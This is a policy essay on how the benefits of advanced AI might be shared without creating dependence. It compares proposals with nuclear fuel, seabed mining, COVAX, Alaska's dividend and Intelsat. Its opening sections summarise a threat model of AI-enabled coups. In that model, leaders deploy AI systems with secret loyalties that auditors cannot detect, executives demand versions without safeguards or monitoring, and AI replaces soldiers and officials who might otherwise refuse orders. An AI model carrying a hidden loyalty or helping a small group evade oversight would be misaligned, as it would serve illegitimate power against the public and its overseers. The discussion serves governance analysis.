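Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey and officials who come to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need, in established democracies as well as in dictatorships. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to themselves, or build secret loyalties into systems they sell to others. A few people might also gain exclusive access to abilities useful for seizing power, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

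The possible size of an AI workforce explains why exclusive access worries them. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems became as efficient as brains, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

expert-level copies at once. One person who controlled them all would have a larger staff than most governments.

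Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two stages. First, there may be fewer leading projects, because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Then, inside a project, AI systems may replace the researchers who now need access to the best model. A chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, and outsiders might not know how capable it was. The executive wouldn't need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

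They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, and make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. But some of the risk may appear before AI reaches that level. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model already makes it easier for a small group to attack important digital infrastructure.

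A dividend does nothing about this danger, because it doesn't change who can use the model. Publishing the weights would end exclusive access but could also arm terrorists. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different degrees of access for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Several government bodies oversee it, with no wide sharing |
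| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Defenders of critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public, and otherwise at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

By this standard, a model can stay closed to the public without being under one person's control. Project Glasswing partly fits the second row. It gave Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and other selected partners access to Mythos for defence, but Anthropic led the coalition and controlled access. Davidson and colleagues also propose that several parties monitor defensive work, because someone who finds a flaw might exploit it instead of reporting it.

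### How shared benefits can become a means of pressure

A state can use shared benefits against a recipient without any coup. Most obviously, it can threaten to withdraw a service once the recipient relies on it. Dennis and colleagues also describe a deal that is bad for the recipient from the first day. A leading state restricts trade in a technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offers to ease the restriction for countries that sign an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. A country that compares the offer only with the restricted market will think it has gained, so it should also compare the offer with what it could have bought before the restriction.

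Safety conditions can have a similar effect even when the donor's reasons are sincere. For example, the donor might supply chips with built-in monitoring to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model on them. The recipient then gets computing power but can't use it independently. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states accepted limits for the sake of security and have increasingly resented the privileges of the nuclear powers. A neutral inspector who checked only for a short list of named dangers would reduce the problem, but the recipient would still lose some independence.

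Recipients also seldom help write the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven major AI governance agreements made outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Recipients also can't easily enforce a promise between states, as poor countries know from unmet foreign aid targets.

### What money, taxes and a model of one's own can do

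Income is itself a form of power. Someone with a secure income can leave a bad employer or hire a lawyer, and a country with money can buy chips or pay engineers to come home. Some republican philosophers, including Pettit, have defended a basic income for this reason. But the income has to be large enough to live on and hard for the payer to stop. A $1,020 payment that Congress must approve every year would help a poor family without making it independent. A single payment of $20,500 has about the same value at a 5% return and is hard to take back once paid. It would give the recipient more freedom, but the payer would need about 20 times as much cash at the start.

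A government that can tax and regulate an AI company doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. In June 2026, the US government could order a model withdrawn and have it offline within hours. This argument is strong for the country where the company is based, at least while companies have close rivals and need permits, chips and capital. The European Union also has some power over foreign companies because they want access to its market. A small country can ban a foreign service, but if its hospitals rely on that service, the ban will hurt the country more than the company.

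A country that has downloaded a model's weights may still depend on other countries, because it needs chips and probably has to import them. But a chip export ban would reduce its access to AI more slowly than losing an API account would. If chips last five years and the country replaces a fifth of them each year, a ban would leave it with about 80% of its capacity after one year and 60% after two. That would give it time to negotiate or find another supplier, which an API customer who is cut off doesn't have.

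### Terms that reduce dependence

A recipient that can't get the model can still bargain for terms that limit what the owner may do at will.

| Term | Concern it mainly answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A claim enforceable in court | Income, because the owner can't simply stop paying | Owners will promise less if they can't take it back |
| Guaranteed supply | Dependence, and also prices if the contract caps them | The owner has to keep computing power in reserve |
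| Independent audit | Political or military power gained in secret | Fees, delays and a greater risk of leaks |
| Votes or vetoes | Political or military power, and also prices and rivals | Slower decisions and more political influence |
| A fallback if the owner defaults | Dependence, and threats that exploit it | Spare machines, staff and perhaps another copy to guard |

A legal claim protects the recipient only if breaking the promise costs the owner more than keeping it. If the owner would gain G by breaking the promise, and the recipient has a probability p of winning in court and collecting the money, damages need to exceed

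G / p

For a gain of $100 million and an even chance of collecting, the amount needed is $200 million. If a bank in a neutral country holds the money from the start, collecting is almost certain, and a little over $100 million is enough. The recipient should also hold the claim directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act.

A guarantee of supply has to cover the renewal price, because a monopolist can end a service by making it unaffordable. It should also cover who gets priority when computing power is short. An owner can reasonably refuse to promise that a particular model will always be available, since it may turn out to be dangerous. The contract can instead guarantee a level of service and require the owner to supply the best safe replacement. The owner's government could still override such a guarantee.

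An audit has to cover unreleased models and how senior executives use them. The auditors also need strong AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues warn that a company far ahead of everyone else could hide a secret loyalty that no outsider had the skill to find. Auditors can report a problem, but someone else needs the power to stop it.

Voting shares can provide some of that power. Davidson and colleagues prefer contracts between AI companies and governments that let each side veto especially dangerous projects or uses. They think such contracts would be fairly easy to introduce. If a president alone held the government's veto, recipients might depend on the president instead of the owner. Dividing the veto between the executive and the legislature would make abuse harder but also slow the response in an emergency.

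A fallback reduces the concessions a foreign state can demand by threatening to cut off an AI service. Suppose a ministry would lose $1 million for each day without its service and would need 90 days to move to another. A state that threatened to cut it off could demand concessions worth up to $90 million. If the ministry had rehearsed the move and could complete it in two days, that limit would fall to $2 million. A fallback that cost $10 million a year could be worth buying if the ministry expected such threats, even though, with a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, it would save an average of only $4.4 million a year in lost service.

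If no other model is good enough, the fallback would have to be a copy of the owner's weights. A trustee could hold the copy and release it only if the owner went bankrupt or broke the guarantee of supply. A second copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from, so it should go only to a licensed operator that keeps the safeguards in place. The owner's government would have to approve the transfer in advance, and the recipient would need access to enough chips to run the model. The owner would also have to deposit each new version, or the copy would soon be out of date.

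## What happened when earlier technologies were shared this way

Governments and companies have made similar deals over earlier technologies and resources, some of them more than fifty years ago. The table shows what the side in control offered, whether recipients got it, and who kept control.

| Case | What recipients were to get | Did they get it? | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Cheap explosions for digging and drilling | No | States with nuclear weapons |
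| Reactor fuel | Enriched uranium | Usually, if they were on good terms with suppliers | States that enrich uranium |
| Seabed mining | Payments and, at first, a right to buy the technology | Not by mid-2025 | Mining companies and the states behind them |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Doses | Yes, but many came late | Manufacturers and the states where they produced |
| Alaskan oil | A yearly dividend | Yes, in amounts that politicians set | The state government and oil companies |
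| Intelsat satellites | Service, profits, technical data and votes | Yes | The United States at first, then the members jointly |

### Peaceful nuclear explosions that nobody ordered

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire any nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful use. Article V instead offered them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which states with the devices would provide without discrimination and under international observation. According to *Text of the Treaty*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the charge for each device had to be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development. An AI company that made the same promise would sell its model's answers for little more than the cost of running the model, and recover none of the cost of training it.

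In the late 1950s, Edward Teller and other physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California proposed using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas, partly to head off a ban on nuclear testing. The United States carried out 27 such tests and the Soviet Union 124, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. Some worked. In 1966, a Soviet explosion sealed a gas well that had burned for almost three years. But the gas from three American tests contained too much radioactive tritium to sell, and no American company ever used the method commercially.

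The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, prepared to handle requests for nuclear explosions. It opened a special unit in January 1975 and set up an advisory group that last met in 1977. In 1976 it sent a mission to Egypt to look at the Qattara Depression, a desert basin that Egypt hoped to flood with seawater to generate electricity. Egypt didn't ask for any explosions afterwards, and the agency knew of no other requests, according to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995). A footnote in a mid-1970s IAEA article mentions Romania in connection with oil wells and Czechoslovakia in connection with gas, so there may have been a few early inquiries.

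In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, which made the recipients' side of the bargain permanent. Five years later, they agreed to interpret Article V in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to the NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000). Members of the test-ban treaty promise not to carry out a weapon test or "any other nuclear explosion". By April 2026 nobody expected Article V to deliver anything, although the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports that the test-ban treaty still wasn't in force.

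The failure probably did recipients little harm. Most had joined to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons, or for help with nuclear power, and few would have wanted a nuclear explosion on their own territory. A country that gave up its own AI programme mainly for the promised benefits would be harmed more if they never arrived.

Nuclear explosives resemble AI in that nobody could separate the peaceful device from the weapon. India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful, but that reassured few other governments. An AI model that finds software flaws is just as hard to confine to peaceful use. The comparison is weaker on the value of the benefits, since hundreds of millions of people already use AI every week. It applies better to benefits that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as cures from a future model. A negotiator who is promised such benefits could ask for a cash payment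 if they don't arrive by a fixed date.

### Reactor fuel in place of enrichment

Most reactors need enriched uranium, in which 3% to 5% of the atoms split easily, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. The machines that make this fuel can also enrich uranium to about 90%, enough for a bomb. In Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties affirmed an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and they have argued ever since about whether that right includes enrichment. States that already enrich uranium have therefore offered to sell others the fuel.

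This has worked for the United Arab Emirates. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the country promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. A South Korean company then built it four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. In 2012 the Emirates signed fuel contracts with six suppliers from several countries, so they didn't rely on American goodwill alone.

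The IAEA also owns an emergency reserve of 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years. A country can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. It must also accept full inspections and have no inspection dispute before the agency's board. The reserve opened in 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that nobody had requested any of it. The reserve may still have weakened suppliers' threats by giving buyers a fallback, but the inspection rule could exclude the countries most likely to be cut off for political reasons.

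Iran is the hardest case for sharing benefits instead of capabilities. In the 1970s it bought a stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France. The arrangement broke down after the 1979 revolution in a dispute over contracts and loans, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

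In September 2026, US energy secretary Chris Wright said that the United States could supply nuclear fuel from abroad if Iran gave up enrichment (Зеркало.az, *США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо*, 2026). Later that month, US ambassador to the UN Mike Waltz said that Washington had already offered to sell Iran uranium for civilian use during talks to end the war between them (Grenada Chronicle, *Mike Waltz*, 2026). By early November Iran had sent its own nuclear proposal, but an Iranian official said that Iran would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands (Al-Monitor, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). Accepting American fuel would make Iran's reactors depend on a government Iran had recently fought.

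A cut-off hurts a nuclear fuel customer more slowly than an AI customer. A reactor runs for a year or more on each load of fuel, and its operator can store the next load. Fable 5, by contrast, stopped responding within hours of the US government's order in June 2026. AI customers can't stockpile a chatbot's answers to questions that haven't come up yet. The closest AI equivalent to a fuel store is a downloaded model with enough chips to run it.

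### A duty to transfer seabed technology, dropped before mining began

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared these minerals "the common heritage of mankind". They created the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and planned a mining company, the Enterprise, which the Authority would own.

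Annex III of the convention gave poorer countries a claim to sites, technology and money. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise, for payment on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't find anything as good on the open market. Developing countries that worked a reserved site had a similar claim. One payment option for the company was a charge of 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. On metals worth $1 billion a year, the charge would have been $50 million a year at first and $120 million later.

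The United States refused to sign, partly because of the compulsory transfer, and West Germany and Britain did not sign either. By late 1993 enough states had ratified the convention to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries, and most of the states whose companies could afford to mine had not ratified it.

Governments therefore rewrote the terms in a 1994 agreement. They cancelled the transfer duty, so the Enterprise and developing countries now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help them get it in ways that respect intellectual property. The agreement also removed the 5% and 12% rates but still required miners to pay. The Authority would set new rates similar to those for mining on land.

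By mid-2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but it hadn't finished its rules for commercial mining and had no mining royalties to share. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, had gained access to some of the reserved sites through subsidiaries backed by Nauru and Tonga. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Within days the company's US subsidiary applied for a permit that would let it mine without the Authority's approval.

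The same thing could happen to an AI treaty that required companies to hand over their models. States with frontier developers might stay out, and the others might then drop the requirement so that those states would join. Recipients could be left with a right to payments but no agreed rates. They would do better to settle the rates before they give up a claim to the technology.

No country owned the deep seabed, so governments could claim it for everyone and require a licence to mine it. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and don't need an international body's permission to train them. Delay also matters more with AI. The seabed minerals will still be there in thirty years, but an AI company could earn most of its profits, or build a lead that no rival could close, while governments were still negotiating the royalty.

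### Vaccine doses without the know-how

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research coalition CEPI set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and distribute them around the world. Donors funded doses for 92 poorer countries and territories. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. By Gavi's count, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories when it closed at the end of 2023.

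COVAX supplied about three quarters of the doses that low-income countries received, and Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths. By the end, 57% of people in the 92 poorer economies had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 67% worldwide. But many doses arrived too late to do the most good. Rich countries had signed large contracts with manufacturers early, and COVAX relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose at home, the Indian government held back exports, including doses COVAX had promised to other countries, and deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November.

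The WHO also tried to spread the ability to make vaccines. In June 2021 it announced an mRNA technology transfer programme centred on Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, which would train manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. The WHO asked Moderna and Pfizer to share their methods, but neither did, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information about Moderna's vaccine. By February 2022 they had made small batches in the laboratory. When COVAX closed, the programme still had no vaccine on the market.

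So during the emergency, sharing doses saved far more lives than trying to share the technology. This supports sharing an AI model's results when speed matters. But the comparison is partly unfair to the mRNA programme, which had to rebuild a method that its owners could have taught. Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents in poorer countries, but permission to copy a vaccine is of limited use without the know-how to make it.

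A university that downloads an AI model's weights doesn't have to rebuild the method first. It would face Afrigen's problem only when it tried to build the next model. But a customer of an AI service loses access immediately if the service stops, while a vaccinated person stays protected if deliveries stop. A government might also keep scarce computing power for users at home, as India did with vaccines.

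### The missing annex of the Pandemic Agreement

After these experiences, governments tried to agree on terms before the next pandemic. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to the WHO. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. In exchange, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data.

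Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex, and the agreement can't take effect without it. They have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025. The latest ended in November 2026 with progress but no agreement, as News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported, and they have planned three more for January to March. They aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

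One dispute is about how firmly to bind drug companies. Developing countries want binding contracts, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Algeria, speaking for a group of African and neighbouring countries, objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience". The African countries propose that samples and data stay in the country or region they come from. Manufacturers could use them only after accepting conditions on the data and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Indonesia, speaking for another group, said no country wants its pandemic response to depend on charity. Both remarks appear in Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

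In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that samples give these countries much bargaining power. A manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and proving which sample or sequence it used is hard. Love, who works for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, wants governments to impose the duty to share benefits when they authorise or buy a product. Pakistan's negotiator replied that finding a pathogen somewhere isn't the same as getting timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

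Love's argument applies well to AI. A country could demand a share of the benefits in return for its people's writing or medical records, but much of that writing is already online, and a company could train on other countries' data. It would also be hard to show how much one country's data had improved a model. Controlling who may sell to hospitals and ministries is a simpler source of power, although it works best for countries with large markets. Small countries would probably have to negotiate as a group.

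### Alaska's dividend and the governor's veto

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 1976, shortly before oil production began on the state's northern coast, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The constitution bars the state from spending this principal. The fund invests the money, and a state law set a formula for dividends based on the fund's average income over five years.

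The dividend became so popular that in 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so when oil prices collapsed after 2014, it had few other sources of revenue. In 2016 the legislature set aside about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of it. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

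State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature send the fund's income to residents under a standing law, with no yearly vote and no veto. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting aside state revenue permanently for one purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the fund's income. The legislature therefore had to approve the dividends each year like other spending, and the governor could veto them.

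Dividends have since varied widely:

| Year | Dividend per resident |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The 2022 payment included $662 to help with energy costs. The fund still had plenty of money when the payment dropped to $1,000, with more than $80 billion in 2025. Legislators had to choose between larger dividends and public services such as schools, and they usually paid less than the old formula would have given.

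Senator Sanders has used Alaska as a precedent for his AI fund, and the case shows that a public fund can pay dividends for decades. It also shows that an amendment protecting a fund's principal doesn't protect the dividend. To guarantee the dividend, drafters also have to put the payout rule in the constitution or give each citizen a claim that a court can enforce. The drawback is that a government in a crisis couldn't cut the dividend, so it would have to cut services or raise taxes instead.

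An AI fund might face the same pressure as Alaska's. If AI reduced wages, governments that rely on income tax would lose revenue just when people most needed a dividend, and officials would be tempted to spend the fund's income on other things. But AI profits might be rising at the same time, whereas Alaska's trouble began when its oil lost value.

The biggest difference is that Alaska owned the land before companies drilled there, so it could demand royalties and decide where to allow drilling. Residents influence those decisions through elections, but the dividend itself gives them no say over oil production. Governments don't own AI companies' models, so they would have to tax the companies, buy shares or negotiate for a stake.

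### How using Intelsat brought members votes

Intelsat gave its members a share of control as well as service. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a global satellite communications system. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they got service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent in 1969, in time for broadcasts of the moon landing, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

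Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, and negotiators first estimated that use from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, partly because the calculation also counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. The American share couldn't fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. But important decisions needed at least 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, which kept Europe from blocking the decision forever.

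Intelsat's members negotiated permanent terms that took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it chose to share control because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries' consent for radio frequencies and ground stations.

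Sharing control of Intelsat didn't protect competition. Its early agreements ruled out separate regional systems, and it held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The United States also controlled the rockets, and when France and Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. Europe responded by building its own rocket, Ariane. Members of a shared AI project could similarly have votes on the model while one government controlled the chips it ran on.

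Intelsat based votes on use, which also gave poor countries little power because they made few international calls. But they benefited from a rule that everyone pay the same price. When competition forced Intelsat to lower prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones too. Rich countries later lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

An AI project could copy the voting rule, but it would have to decide what counts as use. If each unit of computing earned a vote, a developer that used most of its computing for its own research would get most of its votes that way. Counting only outside customers' use would avoid this, and a fixed cap like the one in 1973 would limit any one member's votes. A project could also give every country a minimum number of votes, so that countries too poor to use much AI still had a say.

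Forethought notes that AI has far more military importance than communications satellites had, which would make the United States less willing to share it. But America depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, which gives those two more bargaining power than they had in 1964, though it helps countries with nothing comparable to withhold less. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* nevertheless draws heavily on Intelsat. It favours a project that has a monopoly on developing very advanced AI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's voting rules would help prevent a dictatorship only if the leading country couldn't take the AI model and leave.

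### Copied weights and a lead that may grow

Intelsat's members could share technical data without giving each country a working satellite network. AI offers less protection against someone taking the whole system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy it in a little over two hours:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

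This makes AI much easier to share than seabed machinery or vaccine production, if its owner is willing, but harder to share with only a few countries. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a project with several member countries could keep the technology from spreading. Forethought suggests giving a small group of founding members full technical access and other countries less. Members could also share decisions about the model while keeping the weights in one place.

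A leader in AI may also be able to extend its lead by using its model to help design the next one. No owner of the earlier technologies, including oil and satellites, could do this to the same degree.

This would make a promise to renegotiate less useful. In 1964 everyone expected America's lead in satellites to decline. Europe accepted weak terms at first because it expected to have a stronger bargaining position later, which it did. Countries that accepted a small share of control over AI for the same reason might find a few years later that the leader no longer needed anything from them. They could protect themselves better by putting the later terms in the first agreement. For instance, the leader's share of the votes could fall from 60% to 40% on a fixed date unless the other members agreed to a delay.
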